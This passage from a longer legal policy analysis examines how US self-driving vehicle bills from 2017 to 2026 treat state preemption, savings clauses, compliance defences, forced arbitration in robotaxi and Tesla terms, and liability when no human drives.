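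1. A jury's finding is not a "law, rule, or standard". The preemption clause then never reaches the lawsuit, and the savings clause has nothing to save.
2. A jury's finding is a "law, rule, or standard", as the Court's reasoning on "requirements" in *Riegel* might suggest. The preemption clause then bars the lawsuit, and the savings clause can't rescue it, because it ranks below.

The savings clause makes no difference on either reading. The Center for Justice & Democracy raised this objection in 2018 and cited *Geier*, but *Riegel* would have been better support because the preemption clause in *Geier* did not cover the lawsuit.

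The clause might still have worked in practice. Judges dislike readings that make a provision useless, and a judge who followed Breyer's approach would probably have read "law, rule, or standard" as covering only enacted rules. The committee may also have had the sensible aim of stopping a state from regulating vehicle design through a damages statute. But the crash victim would have had to win the argument over that phrase in court, possibly more than once, before anyone heard the facts of the crash. The expense alone would have deterred some of the contingency-fee lawyers whose calculations the previous section described.

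### The draft of 3 December 2018

Senators John Thune and Gary Peters, the bill's lead sponsors, released a revised draft in the last weeks of that Congress. It made three changes that bear on lawsuits.

The draft dropped "subject to" for common-law claims and provided that nothing in the new preemption paragraph could "be construed to exempt a person from liability at common law." Even a court that considered a verdict a kind of state standard would therefore have had to let the case proceed.

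The draft preserved claims under a state statute unless the statute "directly or specifically regulates or prescribes" the design, construction or performance of an automated vehicle. It would preserve claims under a general wrongful death act, or under a product liability act that applies to ladders and toasters as well as cars. It would not preserve claims under a statute that made companies pay damages for running a robotaxi without a laser sensor. The committee probably meant its "subject to" wording to have the same effect.

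The draft also defined "design, construction, or performance" to exclude compliance with state traffic laws and rules of the road. Without that definition, a maker could argue that stopping at a red light is part of its software's performance, so states could not regulate it.

The draft's savings language limited only the new preemption paragraph, so once NHTSA issued a standard, a manufacturer could still argue, as Honda had, that a lawsuit obstructed federal policy. To satisfy cycling and pedestrian groups, the drafters also required the safety evaluation report to cover how a vehicle detects and responds to pedestrians and cyclists. Because preemption covered the same subjects as the report, this requirement seems to have widened the area that states could not regulate.

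Eno reported that Senators Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey still had concerns. Representative Jan Schakowsky, whom it described as the lead Democratic sponsor of the House bill, found the draft "woefully short" on safety, data security, privacy and accountability. Neither complaint was mainly about the savings clause. Eno reported that the trial lawyers' chief grievance by then was arbitration.

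### The safety case as a trigger in 2026

The sponsors of the 2026 bill gave up the broad formula about design, construction and performance. Their text exists in two main versions, the discussion draft of 5 January, U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), and the replacement text that Bilirakis offered in February, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). Both would bar two kinds of state law:

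- any law that prohibits a company, "in whole or in part", from making, selling or introducing an automated vehicle, if the company has developed a safety case for it;
- any law that requires makers to report information about crashes to a state or city.

Under the February text, a safety case has to describe the hardware and software, where and when the system can drive, the hazard analysis, and the acceptance criteria, which the maker sets itself. It also has to explain how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as detecting pedestrians and complying with state and local traffic law. Nobody has to approve the document, and the maker gives it to NHTSA only if the agency asks. The ban on state crash-reporting rules would protect even a company that had never written a safety case.

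A state permit system that keeps driverless cars off the road until the state approves them would probably fall under these clauses, but a speed limit clearly would not. A city's cap on the number of robotaxis downtown is harder to classify, since the city would call it congestion management and the company would call it a partial ban.

The savings clause for lawsuits applies "notwithstanding" the preemption clause, so it prevails where the two conflict. In the 2017 Senate bill, the preemption clause prevailed. Compliance with the duty to write a safety case, or with federal crash reporting, "does not exempt a person from liability at common law," so the maker is protected from state regulators but juries can still hold it liable.

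Congress already has a milder model for trucks. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* explains that existing law lets the Department of Transportation set aside a state truck safety rule that is stricter than the federal one if the state rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with the federal rule, or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The highway bill would clarify that this power covers autonomous trucks. An official must therefore examine the state's rule and make a finding, whereas under the SELF DRIVE Act a company's own document is enough. Representative Vince Fong's AMERICA DRIVES Act of July 2025 targets one type of state rule, requirements for a human on board a driverless truck.

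For passenger cars, the SELF DRIVE Act remains the only one of these 2026 bills with such a clause. *Summary of Surface Transportation Reauthorization Legislation* (2026), by the transport technology association ITS America, lists the automation provisions of the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, the bill that the full committee did approve. The listed provisions cover consumer education, owner's manuals and misleading advertising, and none preempts state law on self-driving cars.

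### The coalition letter of January 2026

Fourteen people, most of them from consumer and safety groups, wrote to the leaders of the House subcommittee on 12 January 2026 to oppose the January draft. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026) has the full letter. The signers represented Public Citizen, Consumer Watchdog, the League of American Bicyclists and Brooks's Center for Auto Safety. AAJ did not sign. Besides arbitration, the signers raised five objections, some of which fit the draft's text much better than others.

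The groups claimed that the preemption clause would intrude on state authority over ten subjects, among them traffic law, dealers, insurance, registration, licensing and crash investigation. This overstated the January draft's effect, since an insurance requirement does not prohibit anyone from selling a car. But "in whole or in part" is loose wording, and the January draft had no list of protected state powers to limit it. The February text added a list that covers eight of the letter's ten subjects, including dealer franchise laws, which are also protected in a separate paragraph. The list omits licensing and crash investigation, both of which the 2017 House bill had named. The omission of licensing gives states that license robotaxi operators reason to worry.

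The groups also wrote that the bill would prevent state officers from enforcing the rules of the road or investigating a crash, but the text did neither. It stopped states from requiring manufacturers to report crash information, which would hamper an investigation but not forbid one. The February version is no narrower, since it bars any requirement to report "information about a covered crash", where the January draft referred to crash data.

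The letter was mostly right about the safety case, which the groups compared to a quiz that makers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". But NHTSA could request the document, which is easier than the subpoena the groups described. The groups were also wrong that the bill mandated no federal safety regulation, because it required the Department to issue a safety standard by 30 September 2027. However, that standard would only require makers to complete a safety case. The February text allows the Department to set standards for the listed competencies but requires only a report with recommendations within four years. States would therefore lose the power to exclude a vehicle before any federal rule existed on how well it must drive.

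The groups thought the savings clause was so ambiguous that it threatened negligence and product liability claims. They were probably wrong about ordinary claims, because the preemption clause displaces only laws that prohibit sales or demand crash reports, and an award of damages does neither. This is true even though the clause uses broad terms, including "requirement" and "provision having the force and effect of law", which the Court has held can reach the common law. The risk is from unusual claims, such as a claim that a company should have kept a model off the road entirely until it could handle snow. A defendant could call a verdict on that claim a partial ban. The "notwithstanding" wording should defeat that argument, but a plainer sentence would prevent it.

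Finally, the letter attacked a bracketed passage that made the automated system itself the legal "driver". The February text dropped it.

The sponsors thus met some of the objections by redrafting. The letter may not have been the reason, since Brooks had raised much the same points in testimony and the dealers had their own lobby. Industry groups such as the Chamber of Commerce based their case on uniformity. In a letter supporting the highway bill, AVIA, the self-driving industry's association, stressed that its members had driven more than 360 million autonomous miles and that China was trying to dominate the industry. These arguments support overriding state bans and permit rules but not restricting lawsuits, and the February text mostly reflects that difference.

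### Turning "does not exempt" into "exempts"

Trucking companies, trailer makers and vehicle lessors have sought a separate change that would make meeting a federal standard a complete defence to some lawsuits. The savings clause in subsection (e) currently rules out this "compliance defence".

On 20 May 2026, Representative Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, filed an amendment to the highway bill that would change subsection (e). The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) replaces "does not exempt" with "exempts" and adds a few words at the end, so that complying with a federal standard would protect a company from common-law liability "for failure to exceed such standard".

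The Williamson family would have lost under that wording, because their complaint was that Mazda should have done more than the standard required. The wording could also reach manufacturing defects. If a car leaves the factory with weak brakes because of a bad part, but still stops within the distance the federal standard allows, a victim would argue that its brakes should have been as good as those on the model's other cars. The maker could call that a complaint about failing to exceed the standard.

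The highway bill does not contain Mast's language. He filed it as an amendment, but the committee took no action on it, according to AMPO (2026), the association of metropolitan planning organizations. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's official list, *BUILD America 250 Act Markup Amendments*, does not mark it as withdrawn, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Detail on T&I Adopted Amendments* does not include it. AMPO's summary describes the amendment as a protection for truck rental and leasing companies, but the amendment's text would protect any person, including the makers of ordinary cars.

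The committee did adopt a narrower amendment, by 36 votes to 28. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Bresnahan of Pennsylvania* (2026) provides that vehicle rental and leasing companies have no duty to add equipment that federal standards did not require when the vehicle was made or first sold. It does not protect manufacturers. The "similar language" in the highway bill that American Trucking Associations' *ATA Backs Bill to Preserve Universal Vehicle Safety Regs* (2026) mentions is probably this clause.

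The committee also rejected, by 34 votes to 30, a proposal that was milder than Mast's in another way. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Amendment Offered by Mr. Nehls of Texas* (2026) would have barred only punitive damages, so injured people could still have recovered their losses. At first, it would have protected only trailer makers whose rear guards met the federal standard. If that could not pass, Mast's broader limit on damages would have struggled too.

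The idea returned on 6 August 2026 in two bills, both titled the Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act. Senators Deb Fischer and Cynthia Lummis introduced S. 5336, and Representative Mike Flood and three other House Republicans introduced H.R. 10050. According to their official titles, the bills would prohibit common-law liability for failing to "manufacture or equip" a vehicle beyond the applicable standards. The word "equip" would extend this protection to trucking companies that choose which optional devices to buy.

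### The case for and against a compliance defence

*Congressman Flood Leads Bicameral Bill Cracking Down on Excessive Trucking Lawsuits* (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, 2026) quotes Alex Rosen of the American Trucking Associations, who contends that NHTSA weighs the evidence through an open process and that its judgment deserves more weight than the hindsight of trial attorneys. A company that buys thousands of trailers can read a federal standard in advance, but it can't predict how a jury will judge the trailer ten years later. The bills' supporters also argue that large verdicts raise insurance premiums and shipping costs. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation endorsed the bills, as did two insurers' associations and Werner, a large trucking company. Insurers have interests on both sides, but they evidently care more about the claims against the truckers they cover.

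The trucking association also attributes the problem to "an ambiguity in current law". This is hard to accept because all nine justices in *Geier* agreed that subsection (e) removes the compliance defence. The bills would reverse a choice Congress made in 1966.

Critics of the self-driving bills have already made most of the opposing case. The 1966 Act defines a safety standard as a minimum, and Breyer warned in *Williamson* against turning nearly every federal minimum into a maximum. NHTSA often takes many years to update a standard, so a company could rely on an old rule long after better equipment had become cheap. The Center for Justice & Democracy points to General Motors, which concealed a deadly ignition-switch defect until a civil lawsuit uncovered it. The case shows that lawsuits can expose what regulators miss, but not how much a jury should award against a company that hid nothing.

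The supporters' strongest argument is that it is unfair to punish a company for obeying the rules, and a drafter can address this without abolishing injured people's claims. Texas, for example, presumes that a product's design was not defective if it met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk, but the injured person can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate. The rejected trailer amendment, which limited only punitive damages, was a similar compromise.

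### One claim under each text

Suppose a driverless car hits a pedestrian in a crosswalk because its software failed to yield, as state traffic law required. No federal standard covers how an automated system responds to pedestrians. If she survives, she sues the maker at common law for a negligent or defective design. If she dies, her family sues under the state's wrongful death statute, and in some states under a product liability statute too.

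| Text | She sues at common law | Her family sues under a state statute |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | Survives | Survives |
| H.R. 3388 (House, 2017) | Probably survives | Uncertain |
| S. 1885 (Senate committee, 2017) | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Senate draft, 3 December 2018 | Survives | Survives |
| H.R. 7390 substitute, February 2026 | Survives | Almost certainly survives |
| Mast amendment, with no standard on yielding | Survives | Survives |
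| Mast amendment, after NHTSA sets a standard on yielding and the car meets it | Fails | Uncertain |
| H.R. 7390 substitute and Mast amendment together, after the 2027 safety-case standard | Uncertain | Uncertain |

H.R. 3388 uses the words "law or regulation," as did the statute in *Sprietsma*, which favors the injured woman. Her family's position is weaker because a product liability act is a law in every sense, and a maker could argue that it is a law "regarding" the vehicle's design. The family would answer that a general statute about defective products does not specifically regulate automated vehicles.

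The February substitute might even help the plaintiffs. The maker's safety case must explain how the car detects pedestrians and obeys local traffic law. The plaintiffs' lawyers could demand the document and ask the jury to compare it with what happened in the crosswalk.

The Mast amendment creates an exemption from liability "at common law" but does not mention statutes, and this gap hurts defendants. A family in New Jersey could argue that its claim arises under the state's product liability act and so falls outside the exemption, while a pedestrian suing over the same defect in a state without such an act would lose. Legislators probably did not intend that difference. The standard on yielding might require a car to stop for a test dummy in 98 of 100 trials. A car could meet the standard and still hit someone, and a claim that it should have done better would be a claim for failure to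 exceed the standard.

The final row of the table combines two proposals that different committees handled, and nobody may have checked how they fit together. The February substitute's savings sentence covers compliance with crash reporting and the statutory duty to write a safety case, but not with the safety standard due in 2027, which appears in a separate paragraph. For that standard, victims would depend on the existing subsection (e), which Mast wanted to reverse. If Congress enacted both changes, a maker with a complete safety case could contend that it had met the federal standard and that the pedestrian was asking for more than the standard required. Her lawyers would respond that a standard about documents sets no level of driving to exceed. They might well win, but a company would still have good reason to try the defence in every serious case.

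### Drafting faults that recur

House drafters have kept reusing the 1966 language that compliance "does not exempt" anyone from liability. Under *Geier*, that language does little for victims once NHTSA issues a standard that deliberately leaves makers a choice, as a safety-case standard might. A drafter who wants lawsuits to survive should provide that nothing in the chapter, and no decision by NHTSA to issue or withhold a standard, preempts a claim for damages. A drafter who prefers the *Geier* result for certain rules could require NHTSA to name those rules when it issues them, which would also answer Thomas's complaint about searching old agency papers.

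The Senate committee included a reference to state statutes in the savings clause in 2017, and the 2018 draft refined it, but the 2026 House texts mention only the common law. The omission matters little while the preemption clause stays narrow, though it would matter a great deal if a later amendment widened that clause without changing the savings clause.

Drafters also have trouble with the old division between how a vehicle performs and how someone operates it. The February substitute preserves state authority over vehicle operation if it is "unrelated to the design, construction, or performance" of an automated driving system. When software does the driving, almost everything about operation is related to performance, so this provision preserves very little state authority. The substitute's separate mention of traffic laws preserves some of the rest. The 2018 draft handled the problem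 better by stating explicitly that obeying traffic law is not "performance".

Under the February substitute, a state loses the power to exclude a vehicle once the maker has developed a safety case "described in" the statute. The newest fault is that the substitute does not specify who decides whether a particular document qualifies. A state that suspected a safety case was inadequate would have no right to see it, and could challenge it only by enforcing its ban and waiting for the company to sue. Congress could instead have preemption begin only after the maker has filed the safety case with NHTSA and the agency has had a fixed time to reject it. Companies would then wait longer for protection, and NHTSA would need staff who can judge the documents.

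## Deciding whether injured people can be sent to arbitration

Even if a bill preserves every kind of lawsuit, a company can keep some of its customers out of court by contract. Under a forced arbitration term, the customer and the company agree to take any future disputes to a private arbitrator. Defenders call this pre-dispute arbitration. The customer usually accepts the term by tapping a button in an app or ordering a car.

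After a crash, the injured customer sends a demand to an arbitration firm such as JAMS or the American Arbitration Association (AAA). The two sides choose an arbitrator, often a retired judge, who hears the evidence and decides who pays, without a jury. A court will enforce the decision and almost never correct a legal error in it. If the customer sues anyway, the company asks the judge to stop the lawsuit and order arbitration. Most of these terms also prevent customers from combining their claims in a class action.

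### Why a silent bill leaves the terms in force

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes written arbitration agreements in commercial contracts "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would cancel any contract. A state judge can refuse to enforce a term that a company obtained by fraud, or one so lopsided that ordinary contract law would reject it. But a state cannot make a special rule against arbitration. In lawsuits over deaths in nursing homes, West Virginia's highest court refused to enforce arbitration agreements in cases of personal injury or wrongful death. In *Marmet Health Care Center v. Brown* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that ruling because the federal act has no exception for those cases.

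A state that wanted to keep robotaxi passengers' claims in court would run into the same obstacle. Congress can override the 1925 act, but a self-driving bill that doesn't mention arbitration leaves it in full effect. A savings clause doesn't help the passenger either, because it preserves her state-law claim but leaves the arbitrator to decide it.

### What the companies' terms cover now

The terms below come from Waymo (2023), Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use*, Avride's *Terms of Service* (2025) and Tesla's *Motor Vehicle Order Agreement*. Avride runs robotaxis that passengers order through other companies' apps. The Uber and Tesla terms were current in 2026.

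| Company | Whom the term claims to bind | Claims it leaves out | Customer's share of filing fees | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Riders and their guests | Small claims; sexual assault or harassment by Waymo staff | Up to $250 | By email within 30 days |
| Uber | Account holders, guests, spouses and heirs | Small claims; individual claims of sexual assault or harassment | No more than a court would charge | Only in some mass filings |
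| Avride | Riders and their passengers | Small claims; sexual assault or harassment; claims arising from loss of life | Up to $100 | None stated |
| Tesla | Buyers | Small claims | None | By letter within 30 days |

All four arbitration clauses cover bodily injury, and only Avride's lets a family sue in court over a death. Waymo's terms also require confidentiality. They limit the company's liability to the price of the ride, except for injuries caused by its negligence or a defect, so an arbitrator could still award a badly hurt passenger her full losses.

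Uber's terms go further than the others. A passenger who rejects a settlement offer and then wins less than the offer must pay the costs Uber incurred after making it. If one group of law firms files 50 or more similar demands within 180 days, Uber can treat them as a forbidden "mass action". An arbitrator, rather than a judge, decides most challenges to the agreement. Uber also offers rides in other companies' autonomous vehicles, and its arbitration agreement covers disputes over those rides unless the passenger's claim is solely against the vehicle's operator. Some operators cover those claims in their own terms. Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides*, which passengers accept before riding in one of its vehicles through Uber, extends Uber's arbitration agreement to disputes with Motional.

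Courts have applied these terms to car buyers. Daily Journal's *Court rules Tesla arbitration agreement valid despite consumer protection claims* (2025) reports that a judge in Orange County, California, ordered the buyer of a Model Y to arbitrate. In Ventura County Superior Court's *Saeed Arjomand Bigdeli vs Tesla, Inc* (2026), a tentative ruling also ordered arbitration for a buyer who had filed no opposition. The judge relied on California's arbitration law after finding that Tesla had not shown that the federal act applied, and inferred the buyer's consent from his ordering the car and taking delivery. Both disputes were about the cars themselves, not crash injuries.

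Older carmakers sell through dealers, so they usually have no sales contract with the buyer. Tesla sells directly to buyers, so it has a contract with them, and a robotaxi ride creates a contract between the company and the rider.

### Guests, app users and bystanders

Pedestrians and drivers of other cars normally have no contract with the company that makes a self-driving vehicle's software. With a few exceptions, a contract binds only the people who accept it, so the woman hit by the bakery's van could sue the maker of the van's software in court, regardless of what that maker's customers had signed.

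Passengers whose ride was ordered by someone else are a harder case. In August 2022 a man in Virginia ordered an Uber for his mother, Ying Feng. She alleged that the driver assaulted her and drove in a way that threw her out of the car. She had never used the app, but Uber argued that her son's acceptance of its terms covered her. In Fairfax County Circuit Court's *Ying Feng v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (2026), the judge refused to order arbitration, reasoning that the son had not acted as her agent and that two parties can't impose a duty on a third person just by giving her a benefit. Another judge of the same court had taken the opposite view of a similar question in 2024, and neither ruling binds other courts.

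An injured person's existing account with a company can also lead to arbitration. In September 2024 a New Jersey appeals court sent a couple's claims over an Uber crash to arbitration because someone had accepted updated terms on the wife's account while ordering food. The couple said their young daughter had accepted them. Uber's present wording covers any dispute "in any way arising between you and Uber", which could include a dispute with a pedestrian who has the app. Many judges would hesitate to read it that way, but the pedestrian might have to pay a lawyer to get a ruling.

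Arbitration terms probably bind only a minority of the people self-driving vehicles now injure, since people in other cars, cyclists and pedestrians are mostly not bound by them. Lawsuits by these people also limit how much a company can hide. If the software fails to notice cyclists, an injured cyclist can demand the company's records in open court. A defect that harms only passengers, such as a door that won't open after a crash, is more likely to stay private. The share of victims bound by arbitration terms would rise if more people rode in robotaxis or bought self-driving cars directly from the maker.

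### The Senate bargain of 2018

Neither of the 2017 bills mentioned arbitration. In a letter dated 2 March 2018, the Center for Auto Safety and other consumer groups asked the Senate to ban it. They warned that buyers dealing directly with a multinational manufacturer would have even less bargaining power than they have with a local dealer (Center for Auto Safety, 2018).

On 18 March, the Uber test vehicle in Tempe killed Elaine Herzberg. Four days later ten Democratic senators wrote to 60 companies developing self-driving technology, CNN (2018) reported. The letter, which appears in Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Ten Senators Seek Information from Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, asked the companies:

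- whether they used forced arbitration terms, and whether they intended to use them for autonomous vehicles;
- whether they would promise to leave such terms out of future contracts;
- whether they would promise not to enforce them against pedestrians or bystanders, or against customers who were hurt or killed.

The senators wanted answers by 5 April, and on that day two associations of carmakers replied with a defence of arbitration. The Center for Justice & Democracy complained that the associations had also misstated the law on people who never signed an arbitration agreement. Blumenthal proposed an amendment that would have allowed arbitration of disputes over automated vehicles only if both sides agreed to it in writing after the dispute arose.

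In May the Supreme Court decided *Epic Systems v. Lewis*. Employees of several companies had agreed to arbitrate individually, then tried to sue together for unpaid overtime, arguing that federal labor law protected their right to act as a group. The Court voted five to four to enforce the agreements because Congress had not clearly intended the labor statute to override the Arbitration Act. The case concerned employment, but drafters of other bills could infer that general language about people's rights would not override an arbitration term. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's claim that AAJ took up arbitration only after this defeat is doubtful, since AAJ's allies had been making the same demand since March.

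The committee staff's draft of 3 December met part of the demand. The clause in the U.S. Senate's *AV START Act* (2018) would have made forced arbitration terms unenforceable "notwithstanding title 9", the part of the U.S. Code that contains the Arbitration Act. That wording is as explicit as *Epic Systems* requires. The clause would have covered claims for death, or for injuries that had led to medical treatment, if they related to the operation of an automated driving system. A court, not an arbitrator, would have decided whether the clause applied.

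Its limits show in some examples:

- A passenger who broke her wrist in a Waymo vehicle could have sued Waymo, which both develops and controls the system.
- The same passenger would probably have had to arbitrate a claim against a company that had only dispatched the vehicle. The clause did not cover firms that merely schedule trips, or sell, lease or maintain vehicles. In 2018 Uber was developing its own system, so the clause would have covered it then.
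- A Tesla owner hurt while using a Level 2 system would have stayed in arbitration, because Level 2 is not an automated driving system.
- So would a buyer who claimed that the company had exaggerated what the car could do, since that claim involves no injury.
- An employee injured while testing a vehicle would have had no protection.

### How the exception rewarded federal standards

The ban would also have expired in stages. Once an NHTSA safety standard was in effect for the "particular aspect" of the vehicle behind a claim, the arbitration term would have applied to later claims about that aspect. The *Summary of Safety Improvements & Additional Edits* (2018), which accompanied the draft, described the ban as a limit on arbitration until the relevant standards took effect.

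As the Eno Center for Transportation pointed out, this gave manufacturers a reason to support timely standards. The Senate sponsors may have thought that useful, since carmakers otherwise had little reason to hurry NHTSA. But under the clause, a weak rule on detecting pedestrians would have sent passengers' claims about pedestrian detection to arbitration just as a strict one would, so manufacturers had an incentive to seek early and undemanding standards. The clause would also have given trial lawyers a reason to oppose federal standards, which they otherwise had little reason to do.

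Courts would also have had to sort claims by the aspect of the vehicle's performance at issue. Suppose NHTSA had issued a standard on detecting obstacles but none on braking, and a robotaxi detected a stopped truck late and braked too gently. The passenger could have sued over the braking, while the company could have sent the detection claim to arbitration. Her lawyer would have paid for two proceedings about one crash, and the company would have spent the first months arguing over which claims belonged in each.

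### Monday's support and Friday's opposition

On Monday 3 December, AAJ told senators that the draft's language adequately preserved state claims and reduced the likelihood of forced arbitration, "but only to the extent" that a vehicle injured or killed someone. In the longer extract in Land Line's *Lawmakers get behind revised AV START Act for autonomous vehicles*, AAJ also said that it could change its mind if the preemption sections changed, and that it had taken no position on the rest of the bill, which it had not yet fully reviewed.

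On Friday, AAJ came out against the bill, telling lawmakers that several new sections would harm the rights of consumers, passengers and other road users. Courtney's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* reports this but does not identify the sections. It also reports that Democrats and allied groups had spent the week criticizing the draft, and that Senator Thune had called the trial lawyers a "big part of the equation" in winning Democratic votes. The bill died a few weeks later.

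The think tank goes slightly too far in treating this as a broken bargain, because in the Monday letter AAJ approved one section and held back on the others. Still, the sponsors had negotiated with AAJ for months and could reasonably have expected that meeting its main demand would settle the matter. Instead, AAJ said only that the section was adequate, which left it free to oppose everything else.

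Congress revived the argument in early 2020. According to Morning Consult's *Self-Driving Bill's Path to Passage Hits a Familiar Obstacle* (2020), a Republican aide said that lawmakers had again agreed to ban arbitration in death and injury cases, but that AAJ now insisted on a complete ban. AAJ denied ever agreeing to a deal and said it had always wanted a complete ban. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members included Lyft, called limits on arbitration a "huge tipping point" in the 2018 talks. Rozen's *Self-Driving Car Bill Drafts Silent on Maker Accountability* reported that staff drafts did not address arbitration and that the Democratic chairman of the House committee opposed forced arbitration in any new bill.

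The technology association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that arbitration should be handled in separate legislation, and pointed to the FAIR Act, which would have banned forced arbitration for consumers and employees generally. The House had passed the FAIR Act in September 2019 by 225 votes to 186, but the Chamber had opposed it, and almost no one expected the Republican Senate to take it up. Leaving the issue to that bill would therefore have kept the existing arbitration terms in place.

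The self-driving bills since then have also left arbitration terms unaddressed. Consumer Federation of America's *Advocates Oppose Forced Arbitration Provisions in Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* (2023) criticized that year's SELF DRIVE Act for this. The 2026 bill doesn't address them either, and the National Association of Consumer Advocates and its fellow signers objected in their January letter. They noted that Waymo now offers rides through Uber and that both companies use arbitration terms.

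### Why dealers and assault survivors succeeded

One of the earliest exceptions Congress made to the Arbitration Act was for the car industry. Under a 2002 law, 15 U.S.C. 1226, a carmaker and its dealer can arbitrate a dispute over their franchise contract only if both consent in writing after the dispute arises. Blumenthal's 2018 amendment copied that requirement almost word for word. Dealers had argued that they had no real choice about a manufacturer's contract, and consumer groups make the same argument about passengers. Yet many dealers still put arbitration terms in the contracts that car buyers sign.

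The second precedent is the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, which took effect in March 2022. It lets people bringing such claims choose whether to arbitrate, even if they had already agreed to do so. It also lets them join a group action even if they had agreed not to. The House passed it by 335 votes to 97 and the Senate by voice vote.

The dealers had several advantages over crash victims. They are established local businesses in nearly every congressional district, they have their own trade association, and they had to defeat only the carmakers. Republicans who usually defend arbitration could support them as small businesses facing large ones. Congress also passed their provision as part of a much larger law on the Department of Justice, so it did not need its own vote.

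Assault survivors had no comparable organization at first, but they had public attention after the #MeToo movement of 2017 and well-known advocates, including the former Fox News presenter Gretchen Carlson. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, sponsored their bill. Some companies had already given way. In his office's *Blumenthal Calls on Uber to Release Sexual Assault Survivors* (2018), Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Uber to stop enforcing its arbitration terms against people who alleged assault or harassment. Uber did so for individual claims within two weeks, and Lyft followed, so the new law had little effect on those companies in 2022.

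Passengers hurt by driverless cars were mostly hypothetical in 2018. The best-known victim, Herzberg, was a pedestrian whose family could have sued without any new law. The passengers' main advocate was AAJ, whose members would earn fees from the lawsuits, which made its demand for protection from arbitration easy to dismiss. That protection was also attached to a bill that carmakers and technology firms wanted, so each side could bargain with it. Supporters of the two successful measures asked Congress only for the exception itself.

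### What studies of arbitration have found

No good study compares what crash victims recover in arbitration and in court. Research on other disputes gives some indication, but all of it has a selection problem, because most claims settle and weak ones drop out at different stages in the two systems.

In *An Empirical Study of AAA Consumer Arbitrations* (2010), Christopher Drahozal and Samantha Zyontz examined 301 AAA cases that ended in an award in 2007. Consumers who brought claims won something in 53 per cent of them, and the winners received about $19,000 on average. Those results are respectable, but the study doesn't compare them with a matched group of court cases, and a consumer who claimed $100,000 and received $5,000 counts as a winner.

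Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) covers 3,945 AAA cases from 2003 to 2007. Employees won 21 per cent of those that reached an award, with a median award of $36,500. Earlier studies of employment trials had found that employees won about 36 per cent in federal court, with a median award of about $176,000, and 57 per cent in state court, with a median of about $86,000. Some of the gap comes from differences between the cases. Judges dismiss many weak employment claims before trial, while arbitrators more often hear them, and employees in the court cases may have earned more and so lost more when they were fired.

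The U.S. Chamber's legal institute reached the opposite result for consumers. Its *Fairer, Faster, Better II* (2020) reported that consumers who brought claims won about 44 per cent of decided arbitrations and 30 per cent of decided court cases. The Chamber campaigns for arbitration, and its comparison has the same weakness as Colvin's, since the two sets of claims may not have been alike.

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, answers a narrower question with a better design. They studied about 9,000 disputes between investors and brokers, nearly all of which have to go to arbitration, so the choice between arbitration and court could not distort the results. The forum sends both sides a random list of arbitrators, and each side can strike names. Arbitrators with a record of favoring the industry were about 40 per cent more likely to be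 chosen than those who favored consumers. The firms appear to know the arbitrators' records, and most investors don't. A robotaxi company that arbitrates often would have the same advantage over a passenger who does it once, unless her lawyer also handles many such cases.

None of these studies can measure how many people never file. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Arbitration Study* (2015) found about 1,850 AAA filings over three years in six large markets for financial products, including credit cards and payday loans. Class settlements in consumer finance made at least 160 million people eligible for relief over five years, although those who were paid received about $32 each on average. This contrast matters more for claims about an overpriced feature or misleading advertising, which few people would pursue alone, than for crash injuries, which differ too much for most courts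 to treat them as a class.

California requires arbitration firms to publish the results of their consumer cases. JAMS handles Waymo's disputes, so its reports could eventually show how robotaxi passengers fare in arbitration.

### The case for arbitration, and the replies

Companies argue that arbitration is quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, and that the savings help customers as well as shareholders. Their terms support part of this. Tesla pays all the AAA's fees, Waymo promises reasonable exchange of evidence, and the passenger can get any remedy a court could give her individually. The January 2026 letter was too sweeping when it said that arbitrators need not follow the law and that arbitration has no rules for obtaining evidence.

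Arbitration's savings matter most for small claims. A passenger with a sore neck and $60,000 in damages may get a hearing in months, and the simpler procedure may make her case worth a lawyer's time. But the case still needs a software expert, which is the main cost, and confidentiality makes it harder for the next victim's lawyer to reuse that expert's work.

For serious injuries, the lawyer's interests and the client's can diverge. On the $900,000 software-defect claim from the earlier table, a lawyer with a one-third fee expects to gain $25,000, and a passenger who won before a jury would keep $350,000 after the fee and costs. If arbitration cut the costs to $150,000 and the award to $600,000, the lawyer would still expect to gain $25,000, but the passenger would keep only $250,000 if she won. These figures are illustrative, and a small enough drop in the award would leave her better off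 in arbitration.

Businesses also point out that people rarely agree to arbitrate after a dispute has begun, because by then one side expects to do better in court. A ban on advance agreements would therefore end most arbitration, including cheap arbitration. This is a fair objection to Blumenthal's amendment, which required both sides to consent, but a weaker one to the 2022 model, under which the injured person decides alone. If arbitration were faster than court and no less generous, many passengers with modest claims would choose it. Companies might then stop offering it, since they would pay to arbitrate the small claims and still face juries in the large ones.

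## Deciding who is responsible when no human is driving

A crash victim who keeps her claim and avoids arbitration still has to name a defendant. Congress has mostly left it to the states to decide who is responsible. State legislators have often done so in a sentence or two of a bill about permits, and several of these provisions cover traffic tickets but not injuries.

In the earlier example, the bakery's driverless van ran a red light and hit a sedan. Lawmakers could make one of four parties legally responsible for the van's driving, or they could leave existing law unchanged.

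| Who answers | What the injured woman must prove | Who gains from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's owner | That the van drove carelessly, even if the bakery did nothing wrong | Makers that sell vehicles to the public |
| The company that runs the fleet | The same, with the fleet company in the place of an employer | Victims' lawyers, and makers that only supply the system |
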